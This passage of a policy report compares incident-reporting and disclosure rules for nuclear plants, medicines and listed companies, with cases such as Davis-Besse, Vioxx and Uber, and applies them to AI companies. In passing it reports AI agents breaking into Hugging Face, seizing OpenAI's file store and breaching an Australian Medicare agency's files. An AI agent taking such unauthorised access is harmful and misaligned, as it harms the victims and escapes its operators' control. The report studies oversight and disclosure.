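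After the telephone call, the company must also send a written account of a reportable event, including its causes and the planned repairs, within 60 days under a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.73. The NRC set this deadline in an October 2000 revision (NRC, 2003). The company can therefore investigate for two months without delaying the basic news.

A long list of reportable events means people must write, read and file reports about events that turn out to be harmless. The NRC says it wants to avoid unnecessary reports on matters of little safety significance. But the eCFR's text of Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors, still requires the one-, four- and eight-hour reports.

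### A duty on directors

Another set of American rules, eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977), usually called Part 21, makes reporting a personal duty. It covers companies that build, own or run nuclear facilities or supply important parts for them. A director or senior officer who obtains information that reasonably indicates a dangerous defect must notify the NRC, unless they actually know that it has already been informed. A manager's assurance that someone will deal with it would not be enough.

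The company has 60 days from discovering a problem to work out whether it could create a serious hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by then saying when it will finish. Once the evaluation confirms a defect, the company has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. A company that used every available day could give its first notice almost ten weeks after discovery. It could take longer still if employees were reluctant to take notes, as some at GM were, because Part 21 defines "discovery" as the completion of the first document that identifies the problem.

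Directors who knowingly and consciously fail to notify the NRC face a civil penalty, and a wilful violation can be a crime. Proving a knowing and conscious failure is nearly as hard as proving bad faith under Delaware's duty of oversight. But the NRC enforces the rule and can inspect the company's records, whereas shareholders must first persuade a judge to let their case continue.

Part 21 also partly solves the problem seen at GM, where board members escaped liability because nobody had told them about the ignition switch. Companies must have procedures to ensure that news of a defect reaches someone with a personal duty to report it. That person need not be a director, since a vice president also counts as a responsible officer. The NRC may therefore hear about a defect before the board does. Companies licensed to run nuclear plants can also meet their obligations, and those of their directors,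 by reporting under 50.72 and 50.73, so the separate deadlines in Part 21 matter mainly for suppliers.

### Ways around the managers

The NRC also takes safety reports directly from workers. 10 CFR 50.7 forbids operators and their contractors to dismiss or otherwise punish workers for raising safety concerns with the NRC or their own managers. Under Part 21, the NRC accepts collect calls from people who want to discuss a safety problem and withholds their names as far as the law allows. Companies must post the Part 21 rules in a conspicuous place at work, so employees can read them without requesting a copy.

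The NRC also stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants. These resident inspectors have offices on site, walk around the plant, read its records and talk to its staff, but the company does not pay their salaries or decide their promotions. A manager who delays a report has to consider that an inspector may already have noticed the event. In most other industries, regulators learn about a company's daily work from documents the company prepares.

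Operators also have safety review committees, some of which include outside experts. The committees examine proposed changes, violations and significant events separately from the people responsible for daily production. Their members have more technical knowledge than most directors and can ask awkward questions, but they work for the operator and depend largely on its engineers for the facts.

### Davis-Besse

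In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, which was about six inches thick. The acid came from cooling water that had leaked through a crack. The lid held and no accident followed, but the NRC considered it a serious safety incident because one of the three barriers between the fuel and the outside world had nearly failed.

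The agency had asked about such cracks the year before. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, responded to an NRC bulletin with five letters. The company argued that its past inspections showed the plant could run safely until a shutdown already planned for February or March 2002. Waiting until then would spare it an extra interruption to production.

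The letters were misleading. The Department of Justice charged two former employees and a contractor with falsely stating in them that engineers had been able to inspect certain parts of the lid and had completed checks for acid corrosion. It also charged two of the men over photo captions that gave too favourable an impression of the inspections. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to keep the plant running beyond 2001.

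AP's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reported that investigations by the company and the NRC concluded that the hole had been growing for at least four years and that managers had ignored the evidence because they were concentrating on profits. The NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) proposed the largest single fine in the agency's history. The next year, the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid federal charges, which it could not recover from its electricity customers. One former employee, David Geisen, received four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

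The eight-hour deadline for reporting serious damage to a safety barrier would have applied as soon as somebody identified the hole, but it did not make anybody look for it. Engineers had skipped or failed to finish the inspections that could have revealed the hole, so for years the company had no confirmed damage to report. An AI company that never searches its agents' logs would likewise have little to report, whatever the deadline.

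The NRC's other safeguards did not fill the gap. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors and review committees, but the reactor lid can be examined properly only during a shutdown, which the operator was trying to postpone. The NRC relied on the operator to describe earlier inspections, and NRC (2006) called the operator's failure to provide complete information central to the case. A fixed deadline stops a company from delaying its report of an event it has recognised, but a regulator that suspects hidden damage must also be willing to shut the plant and look. The NRC let Davis-Besse restart in 2004, after the operator replaced the lid and promised to put safety first, and continued extra inspections there through 2009.

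## Medicines: a named safety officer and independent trial monitors

A trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a side effect that harms one person in fifty thousand. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a medicine, and many of those reports come through the company that sells it. The European Union requires every such company to put one person, the "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", in charge of monitoring its medicines for harm. The company must tell regulators in advance whom to contact, whereas an American nuclear supplier can choose which director or senior officer reports a defect.

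### The qualified person

Article 104 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires a drug company to have a qualified person available at all times. This person must live and work in the EU, and the company must give their name and contact details to the national regulators and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). They are responsible for the company's system for collecting, assessing and passing on reports of side effects.

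Module I of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012) sets out her powers. Romania's regulator, NAMMD, adopted the module in *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013). The qualified person must be an individual, not a department, and regulators must be able to reach her or a deputy 24 hours a day. The company must give her "sufficient authority to influence" its safety work. It should also arrange in advance for a database specialist to help if a regulator calls at night with an urgent question that she needs one to answer.

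The company should also let her see any information she considers relevant, including data from unfinished trials and data held by business partners. It is important that she decides what is relevant. At Boeing, by contrast, managers turned employees' complaints into statistics before the directors saw them, and at OpenAI the Compliance team decides which concerns to pass to the board's safety committee. A qualified person who distrusts a summary can ask for the reports behind it. She can also trigger an audit, and managers should give her a copy of the plan to fix whatever the auditors find. If the company wants to buy another drug maker, it should tell her early enough for her to ask for changes to the safety clauses in the contract.

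NAMMD's text also requires the company to keep a record of how it investigated each safety concern and what it decided, when, and by what process. With such a record, Valukas could have worked out who made the decisions about GM's ignition switch.

On 3 December 2026, the EU published legislation that replaces the directive. Infosalus' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports that most of it will not apply until December 2028, so companies will mostly work under the old rules until then.

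### Seven days and fifteen days

Article 107 gives a company 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect of a medicine on sale, wherever in the world it occurred. A side effect is serious if, for example, it kills a patient, puts them in hospital or leaves them disabled. The company has 90 days to report a non-serious one that occurred in the EU. Both deadlines run from the day after the company learned of the event.

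Separate rules cover medicines still in trials. In the EU and the United States, the company running a trial must report an unexpected reaction within seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days if it was serious in some other way. The company may file an incomplete report within the seven days and send the rest later.

A drug company must report a suspected reaction even if nobody has shown that the drug caused it. If a 68-year-old smoker has a heart attack two weeks after starting a new painkiller, for example, neither his doctor nor the company can know whether the drug was responsible. The company must still report the case because regulators find the cause by comparing hundreds like it. Under EMA's guidance on individual reports, a case needs only four things: an identifiable patient, someone who reported the event, a medicine and a suspected reaction. The time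 limit for reporting starts when anybody working for the company has all four, even a sales representative who hears about the heart attack over lunch with the doctor.

By that standard, OpenAI's deadline for reporting the Medicare breach would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before it told the agency.

The American rule for trials has a weakness like the one GM used. The 15-day deadline starts only when the company determines that an event qualifies for reporting, whereas the seven-day deadline starts when the company first receives the information. A company that is slow to decide whether a serious but non-fatal reaction qualifies therefore gets more time to report it.

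### Telling the regulator before the press

Under Article 106a of the directive, a company must inform the national regulators, EMA and the European Commission as soon as it intends to make a public announcement about a safety concern with a medicine, and no later than the announcement itself. The company must also present the information "objectively" and ensure that it "is not misleading".

An operator of an American nuclear plant has a similar duty to tell its regulator about a planned news release, but the European rule goes further because it also covers the content. A drug company that left its own safety review out of an announcement, as Boeing did after the Lion Air crash, would probably break Article 106a even if every sentence in the announcement were true.

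However, the article does not give regulators a veto, and a company that informs them at the moment of publication leaves them no time to object. Regulators, by contrast, must give each other at least 24 hours' notice of their own announcements, unless public health requires an urgent one. The article also does not require a company to announce anything. That duty would have to come from another rule or from the regulator, which can also publish a warning itself.

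Under Module I, the qualified person helps prepare regulatory action on new safety concerns, including messages to patients and doctors. The module's description of the job does not require the press office to get her approval.

### Trial monitors

In most large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug, and the company running the trial isn't supposed to know either. A data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, is therefore responsible for noticing if one group is dying faster. The committee is made up of a few outside doctors and at least one statistician. They look at the results for each group while the trial is running and recommend whether it should continue, change or stop.

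The company usually appoints the committee and pays its members. According to 2006 guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, the committee makes recommendations to the company, which decides what to do and normally handles any contact with the regulator. Members keep the interim results secret to protect the trial, since doctors who heard that one group was doing better might stop enrolling patients. But secrecy also means that monitors who disagree with the company can tell few people.

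The monitors of AstraZeneca's American trial of its Covid-19 vaccine were in an unusually strong position. The US government was helping to pay for the trial, and its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) had set up the monitoring board. The monitors did not owe their appointment to AstraZeneca, and they knew which government officials to contact.

On Monday 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79 per cent effective at preventing symptomatic illness. The figure was based on 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. Live Science's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine data may be outdated, US safety board says* reports that late that day the monitors alerted the company, NIAID and a second government agency that the announcement might rest on outdated data. NIAID published a statement soon after midnight. According to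 Gale (2021) in Bloomberg, NIAID said the outdated information "may have provided an incomplete view of the efficacy data" and urged the company to review the data with the monitors.

AstraZeneca replied within hours. It said that the figure came from a pre-planned interim analysis with a cut-off date of 17 February, and that a preliminary look at later data gave consistent results, according to HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021). This defence had merit, because setting a cut-off in advance prevents researchers from choosing one that flatters the results. But by 22 March the cut-off was more than a month old, and the monitors had seen newer cases. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) reported that the monitors put the efficacy between 69 and 74 per cent in a letter obtained by the New York Times. The outlet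 described the letter as accusing AstraZeneca of deliberately misleading the public, a much stronger charge than NIAID made in its statement.

On 25 March AstraZeneca published a new efficacy figure of 76 per cent, based on 190 cases. Falsey, Sobieszczyk and colleagues published the full results in the New England Journal of Medicine that September, based on 203 cases. Of the 17,662 people who received the vaccine, 73 fell ill (0.41 per cent), compared with 130 of the 8,550 who received a placebo (1.52 per cent). The vaccinated people therefore had about 27 per cent of the placebo group's risk, so the vaccine was about 73 per cent effective. The published figure, after statistical adjustments, was 74 per cent.

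The company's first number was five points too high, and its second was above the monitors' range. The differences were well within the trial's margin of error and would hardly have changed anyone's decision to get vaccinated. The public rebuke may have done more damage than the wrong number, because several European countries had suspended the vaccine over blood clots only the week before, and NIAID was now telling a nervous public that the manufacturer's figures might be unreliable. A private call and a correction on Tuesday afternoon might have served people better.

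On the other hand, AstraZeneca corrected its figure in three days, and it is hard to think of another case in which outsiders got a company to revise a favourable announcement so quickly. Article 106a would probably not have helped, because the announcement was about how well the vaccine worked, not a safety concern. The monitors succeeded because they had the newer data, did not work for the company and could take their complaint to someone willing to publish it. But they saw the problem only after the press release had gone out, and there might have been no dispute if AstraZeneca had shown them a draft on Sunday.

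### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which went on sale in the United States in 1999, was meant to relieve arthritis with less of the stomach bleeding that older painkillers can cause. To prove this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000 that patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but that 0.4 per cent of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen.

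Merck had seen these results in March 2000 and announced the difference that month. It said that naproxen was preventing heart attacks, much as aspirin does by making blood less likely to clot, and that Vioxx was not causing them. The VIGOR trial could not test this because nobody in it took a placebo. To account for the difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a third at best. But there were few heart attacks in the trial, so the true difference might have been smaller, and some independent scientists found Merck's explanation plausible.

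Edward Scolnick, Merck's head of research, did not at first believe the reassuring explanation about naproxen. In an email on the day he saw the results, he wrote that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and feared that they came from the way the drug worked. He later testified that evidence about naproxen had changed his mind, which may well be true. Even so, doctors heard the reassuring explanation without learning that the company's most senior scientist had first feared the drug was the cause.

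In May 2001 Merck issued a press release that confirmed the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx. In a warning letter that September, the FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible" in view of VIGOR. It also objected that Merck was presenting the naproxen theory to doctors without making clear that it was only a theory. The FDA had known about the heart attacks for more than a year by then, so Merck had informed the regulator much better than it had informed doctors and patients. The drug's label did not describe the heart findings until April 2002.

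In December 2005 the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, published an "expression of concern" about the article. The article had left out three heart attacks among patients on Vioxx, which brought the total to 20, against 4 on naproxen. At least two of the authors had known about the three cases months before it appeared. The authors replied that these cases fell after the cut-off date for heart problems. The editors were not satisfied, because the trial had counted stomach problems, on which Vioxx did well, for about a month longer, and readers could not have known that.

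Like AstraZeneca two decades later, Merck kept to its cut-off date. A cut-off is a sound rule for calculating a result, but it doesn't justify failing to disclose that patients had heart attacks the following week. The article could have mentioned them in a single sentence.

VIGOR's monitoring committee noticed the heart problems in late 1999, let the trial continue and asked Merck to plan an analysis of them. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, in *What Have We Learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), pointed out that the committee's chairman had disclosed that his family owned about $70,000 of Merck shares, and that he received a consulting contract from the company shortly before the trial ended. A monitor whose family owns shares in the company is a poor check on it, though this does not show that he gave bad advice. Letting the trial continue may have been right, since stopping early would have left the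 heart risk even more uncertain. The committee's work also ended with the trial, so no monitor was reading Merck's press release of May 2001 the way AstraZeneca's monitors later read its press release.

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could delay Alzheimer's disease. One of these trials had no monitoring committee, and American rules did not require one. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) used documents from lawsuits to show that in April 2001 Merck's own analysis of that trial and another had counted 34 deaths among patients on Vioxx and 12 among those on a placebo. In July Merck gave the FDA a different analysis, which left out most deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking the drug and showed a smaller gap, 29 against 17. Psaty and Kronmal had worked as consultants for people suing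 Merck, which is a reason for caution about their judgements but hardly affects the counts.

Monitors eventually played a decisive part. In September 2004, the committee overseeing another Merck trial, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon, recommended stopping the trial. Patients on Vioxx were having about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo, a difference that naproxen could not explain. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September, about a week after hearing from the committee, and gave up about $2.5 billion in annual sales. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

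### The inquiry that Merck's board commissioned

In December 2004 a committee of Merck's outside directors hired John Martin, a former federal judge at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, to investigate how senior managers had handled Vioxx. His team worked for 20 months at a cost of about $21 million. Merck published the report, about 1,700 pages with appendices, in September 2006. Martin largely cleared the managers, concluding that they had acted with integrity and had sincerely believed the naproxen explanation, with reasonable grounds.

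Lawyers for the patients dismissed the report as paid for by Merck. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the directors had interests too. Shareholders had demanded that the board sue Merck's executives, and the committee relied on the report when it recommended refusing. Thousands of patients were also suing the company, so a finding of misconduct would have been expensive. Martin may have known all this and still been entirely honest, but his readers would know it too.

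Valukas's inquiry at GM raised similar doubts, though he was much harder on the company's staff. In both cases the board chose the investigator and the question. Martin mainly addressed whether Merck's managers had been sincere, which matters in a suit against executives and may be the natural question for a former judge. For a patient with a weak heart in 2001, the question was whether Merck should have told her doctor that nobody knew if the drug was safe for her. Merck's managers could have been wrong to reassure her even if they were sincere about naproxen.

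Merck's later legal settlements left the argument unresolved. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to end most of the patients' lawsuits, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to pay $950 million to resolve a federal investigation and pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. The civil part of that settlement covered allegations, which Merck did not admit, that its representatives had made misleading statements about the drug's safety for the heart. Some of the most damaging evidence, including the comparison of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, became widely known through the lawsuits. A board that wants outsiders to trust its inquiry could let someone else choose the investigator, or at least publish the underlying documents so that critics can check the conclusions.

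### When the qualified person is only a name

Europe's current rules for the qualified person came into force in 2012, too late for Vioxx. Had they applied, Merck's qualified person would have been entitled to see Scolnick's doubts and the Alzheimer's figures, and Module I would have made her responsible for the completeness of what Merck told regulators. She could also have contacted EMA directly. But she could not have stopped the May 2001 press release, and Merck could have dismissed her immediately.

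The most serious gap is that the parts of Module I on the qualified person do not protect her from dismissal. European data protection law is better in this respect, because a company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. That officer also reports directly to the highest level of management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. Drug regulators do find out when a company changes its qualified person. According to *How to register a QPPV?*, the company must name a successor within 10 calendar days, and the old name stays in EMA's database until the new one is registered. An inspector who sees three names in two years can ask why, which gives some protection, but only after a qualified person has lost her job.

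Companies can also fill the post cheaply. NAMMD's text lets one person serve several companies, as long as she can meet all her obligations, and lets a company subcontract the role to an outside firm. This is sensible for a small company with one old, well-understood drug. But it can also leave a busy consultant answering for a company whose sales staff she has never met and which has little contact with her beyond naming her on a form. The company stays legally responsible, but she depends on it for information and for the renewal of her contract.

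Even a strong safety officer can act only on the reports that reach her. In 2012 EMA announced that British inspectors had found about 80,000 reports that the drug company Roche had collected through a support programme for American patients and never assessed as possible side effects. They included 15,161 reports of deaths. Many of the patients had been seriously ill, and EMA later concluded that the missing reports did not change the balance of benefits and risks for Roche's medicines. The reports could go unassessed without anyone hiding them, because they stayed in a programme set up to support patients instead of going to the people who assessed side effects.

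The inspectors found the reports because they had the right to visit and look through the company's files. A qualified person gets much of her authority from this right to inspect. When she tells a chief executive that a report must go out by Friday, he knows that the regulator can call her, expects the report and may send someone to check. An AI company could give a safety officer the same title and access to information, but without a regulator expecting to hear from her, she would have to rely on the chief executive's goodwill.

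## Securities law: getting bad news to the people who approve public statements

Roche did not assess some reports of patients' deaths because they stayed in the wrong part of the company. American law has required listed companies to guard against a similar failure in their reports to investors since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose chief executives denied knowing that the accounts were false. It made this excuse harder to use by requiring a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign every annual and quarterly report. They can go to prison for certifying a report that they know to be false.

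The two executives must also evaluate the company's disclosure controls and publish their conclusions. The controls must ensure that senior managers learn even of facts the company may never publish, because someone has to see a fact before judging whether it matters.

At many listed companies, a disclosure committee does most of this work. Its members are managers, not directors, who read draft reports, ask each part of the business for bad news and advise the two executives who sign. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recommended such committees in 2002 and suggested including the head of accounting, a senior lawyer, the head of risk and the head of investor relations. Because the head of investor relations has a professional interest in the share price, a disclosure committee is not independent of investors' reactions, but it does make it harder for one manager to keep a problem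 quiet.

The committee mainly has to judge materiality. Under two Supreme Court rulings, from 1976 and 1988, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, the company considers both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of the company's value would probably be material. At a company worth a trillion dollars, a $5 million loss would not be material even if it was certain to happen and the money was compensation for a death.

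### Four business days

On 26 July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule on cybersecurity incidents. A listed company must file a public notice under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). The notice describes the incident and its likely effect on the business. If the company doesn't yet know something the form asks for, it must say so and add it later.

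This deadline has the same weakness as GM's five working days, because it starts only when the company reaches a decision. The SEC tried to fix this by requiring companies to judge materiality "without unreasonable delay". Its example of such a delay was a company that leaves the judgement to a board committee and then deliberately postpones the committee's meeting. GM's six-week gap between meetings about the ignition switch might have failed this test.

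The US Attorney General can postpone a notice that would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days for national security alone, according to JD Supra. AT&T used the exception in 2024, after learning in April that hackers had copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, so customers did not hear about the breach until July.

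Companies have disliked the rule from the start. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected that a public notice could alert other attackers to a weakness before the company had fixed it. The SEC partly addresses this objection by letting companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response. In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not reported being hacked.

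The rule was still in force in April 2026, when five financial trade associations asked the SEC to repeal it. Gharia (2026) summarises their case in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*. They argued that the deadline takes staff away from stopping the attack, and that investors can sue over early notices that turn out to be incomplete. If the SEC kept the rule, they wanted it to cover only incidents that cause "actual harm", which would exclude near misses. Banking groups had also petitioned for repeal in 2025.

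SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard for disclosure. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes what looks like a line-by-line review of the rules on non-financial reporting. The four-day notice might survive, since it already depends on materiality. A companion rule, Item 106, looks more vulnerable. It requires every listed company to describe how its board oversees cybersecurity and how directors learn about the risks, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The trade associations say the resulting disclosures are boilerplate.

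The four-day rule would fit many AI incidents badly because it covers only unauthorised events that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them. If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified, because the agents had also taken control of OpenAI's file store. The Medicare breach probably would not have, since the agent endangered an Australian agency's files, not OpenAI's. The rule requires victims to tell their own investors, but does not require the company whose agent broke in to tell the victim.

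### Where the news stopped

By December 2014, Yahoo's security team knew that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of users. The team told senior managers and company lawyers. According to the SEC, Yahoo did not tell its auditors or outside counsel, who could have advised on whether to disclose the theft. For almost two years, Yahoo described data breaches only as a risk in its reports to investors. When it agreed in 2016 to sell its main business to Verizon, it filed a contract stating that it was unaware of any material breach.

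Yahoo announced the theft on 22 September 2016. Its market value fell by nearly $1.3 billion, or 3 per cent, and Verizon cut its purchase price by $350 million (Willkie, 2018). In 2018 the company, by then called Altaba, paid $35 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the SEC's first case against a listed company over disclosure of a cyber breach. Yahoo's lawyers, like GM's, had done little with the warning they had. A committee of Yahoo's own board had concluded that they knew enough in 2014 to justify further inquiry and did not pursue it.

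In May 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurance company, that anyone could open more than 800 million images of its customers' documents on its website, some showing social security numbers. First American issued a statement that evening saying it had acted immediately. Its security staff had found the flaw in January and failed to fix it on time, but the executives who approved the statement didn't know this. In 2021 the company paid $487,616 to settle with the SEC, which had accused it only of poor disclosure controls, not of lying. A company can therefore break the rule on disclosure controls even if its executives believe what they publish.

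Blackbaud, which sells software for managing donations to charities, told customers in July 2020 that a hacker had not reached donors' bank details or social security numbers. Within days, technical and customer relations staff learned that the hacker had taken some of both. They did not tell the executives responsible for disclosure, and Blackbaud had no procedure that required them to. Its next quarterly report, in August, left out the theft and treated the loss of such data as hypothetical. Blackbaud corrected itself at the end of September and paid $3 million in 2023. First American and Blackbaud also settled without admitting or denying the findings.

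Blackbaud's mistake would be easy for an AI company to repeat. Investigators keep learning things after the first announcement, when the people who approved it have moved on to other work. Somebody has to be responsible for telling them when new findings contradict what they approved.

After the Yahoo settlement, the law firm Haynes Boone advised companies to bring all cybersecurity matters, even attempted breaches, to the disclosure committee, senior officers and directors. No large company could follow this advice literally, because attackers constantly try to breach its systems. Someone has to choose which events to report to them, and a wrong choice can go unnoticed for months.

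### Uber's security chief

In November 2016, two hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, to say that they had stolen Uber's data, which included records on 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, Sullivan had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a previous breach. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards people who report flaws. The hackers signed agreements promising silence and falsely stating that they had taken no data.

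Sullivan had told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, whom prosecutors never charged. An in-house lawyer assigned to the security team also knew, but the FTC, which was still investigating Uber, did not. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, arrived in 2017, Sullivan edited a summary for him to remove the fact that the hackers had taken data. Khosrowshahi found out anyway, dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public that November. The hackers had meanwhile tried the same extortion on another company, Lynda.com.

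A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, Sullivan argued among other things that Uber's agreement with the hackers had authorised their access after the fact, which would have left no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

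Uber was still a private company, so the SEC's rules on disclosure controls did not apply to it. Sullivan's crime was hiding the breach from a regulator that was already investigating the company. His case also shows the risk of giving the disclosure decision to the security team alone, since its chief may be protecting his own record. A disclosure committee would at least have shown the payment to an accountant and a lawyer from outside his team.

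### SolarWinds

The SEC was less successful against SolarWinds, whose software Russian spies had used to enter the networks of American government agencies and companies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's defences. It quoted blunt internal messages from employees about how weak those defences were. Security chiefs from other companies warned the court that their staff would stop writing frankly if regulators used such messages as evidence of fraud.

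The SEC also alleged that SolarWinds had inadequate disclosure controls. Two customers had reported suspicious activity in 2020, months before the company discovered the hack. Under its response plan, staff scored each incident and told the chief executive about those scoring two or higher. They scored both reports zero. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed this claim along with most of the case. He reasoned that SolarWinds had a sensible system and that staff's mistakes in using it did not prove it was defective. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025.

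The ruling is fair to companies that try to comply, but it leaves a gap for AI incidents. OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the German wiki because it treated misalignment as a research question. If a listed company had sensible rules for sorting incidents and its staff misclassified such an event, the SEC would struggle to show that the company's disclosure controls had failed.

Engelmayer's ruling is somewhat reassuring for companies that disclose early. SolarWinds announced the hack two days after learning of it, and the SEC complained that the announcement omitted the two earlier reports. The judge found the announcement blunt enough about the danger, given how little time the company had to investigate. This weakens the trade associations' argument that companies risk liability by giving quick, incomplete notice. But the ruling is one trial judge's opinion, and investors may still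 sue.

### Evidence that managers wait

In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), Kothari, Shu and Wysocki tested whether managers delay bad news. If managers release good news early and save up bad news, share prices should move more when a company announces bad news than when it announces good news. The researchers found this pattern when companies changed their dividends or forecast their own earnings, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news.

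The threat of lawsuits can also push companies to disclose bad news early. Skinner found in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) that companies warned investors ahead of about a quarter of their very bad quarterly results, but fewer than a tenth of other results. Investors who have lost money often sue, and an early warning limits the damages. But a bad quarter becomes public within weeks anyway, whereas people outside the company may never find out what an AI agent did.

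Cyberattacks are a closer comparison. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies announced themselves with attacks that outsiders exposed. Share prices fell by about 0.7 per cent in the month after a company announced an attack, and by about 3.6 per cent in the month after outsiders exposed one. The researchers inferred that companies hide their more serious attacks. Investors' anger at the concealment could explain part of the difference, and the data omit attacks that nobody exposed. All three studies also predate the four-day rule.

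### Important to investors

Securities law can force bad news up to the people who approve a company's public statements without making the company tell the people in danger. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI harms appear in companies' SEC filings, using 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, the company had filed both before and after, so the researchers could check whether it had ever mentioned that type of risk to investors.

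In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved. Companies had disclosed it for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the kind involved when changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

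Half is a generous figure, because even a vague sentence about the right type of risk counted. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues used AI models to sort the incidents and filings, and checked samples against a human's judgement. They do not claim the companies broke the law, since a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in Alphabet or Amazon.

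The share of AI incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but this may only mean that more companies now list every AI risk their lawyers can identify. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to mention cyber risks whether or not they were especially exposed, and the mentions became less useful for predicting breaches. When an AI incident matched a risk the company had already disclosed, the company usually left the disclosure unchanged or revised it only in general terms.

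Lawyers have good reasons to draft this way. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that investors cannot sue under the SEC's main antifraud rule over pure silence, only over statements that an omission makes misleading. A company that publishes a specific account of an incident gives investors something to challenge. Penalties for misleading statements, such as those Boeing and Muilenburg paid over the 737 MAX, encourage accuracy, but a company can also avoid them by saying as little as possible.

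In one case, Congress has required companies to notify investors of a danger to people. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a listed mining company must file an 8-K within four business days of receiving a government imminent-danger order for a mine, whether or not the order is material. Because the order triggers the filing, managers don't decide whether to disclose. The company must also list its safety violations in its annual and quarterly reports, and a study that Allmendinger and colleagues cite found that injuries fell after this requirement began. A similar rule for AI would need an authority that issues such orders, or a list of reportable events as clear as the nuclear regulator's.

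### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's delay

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on Nasdaq. Trading began on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). It was the first company that mainly builds frontier AI models to go public, though Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been listed for years.

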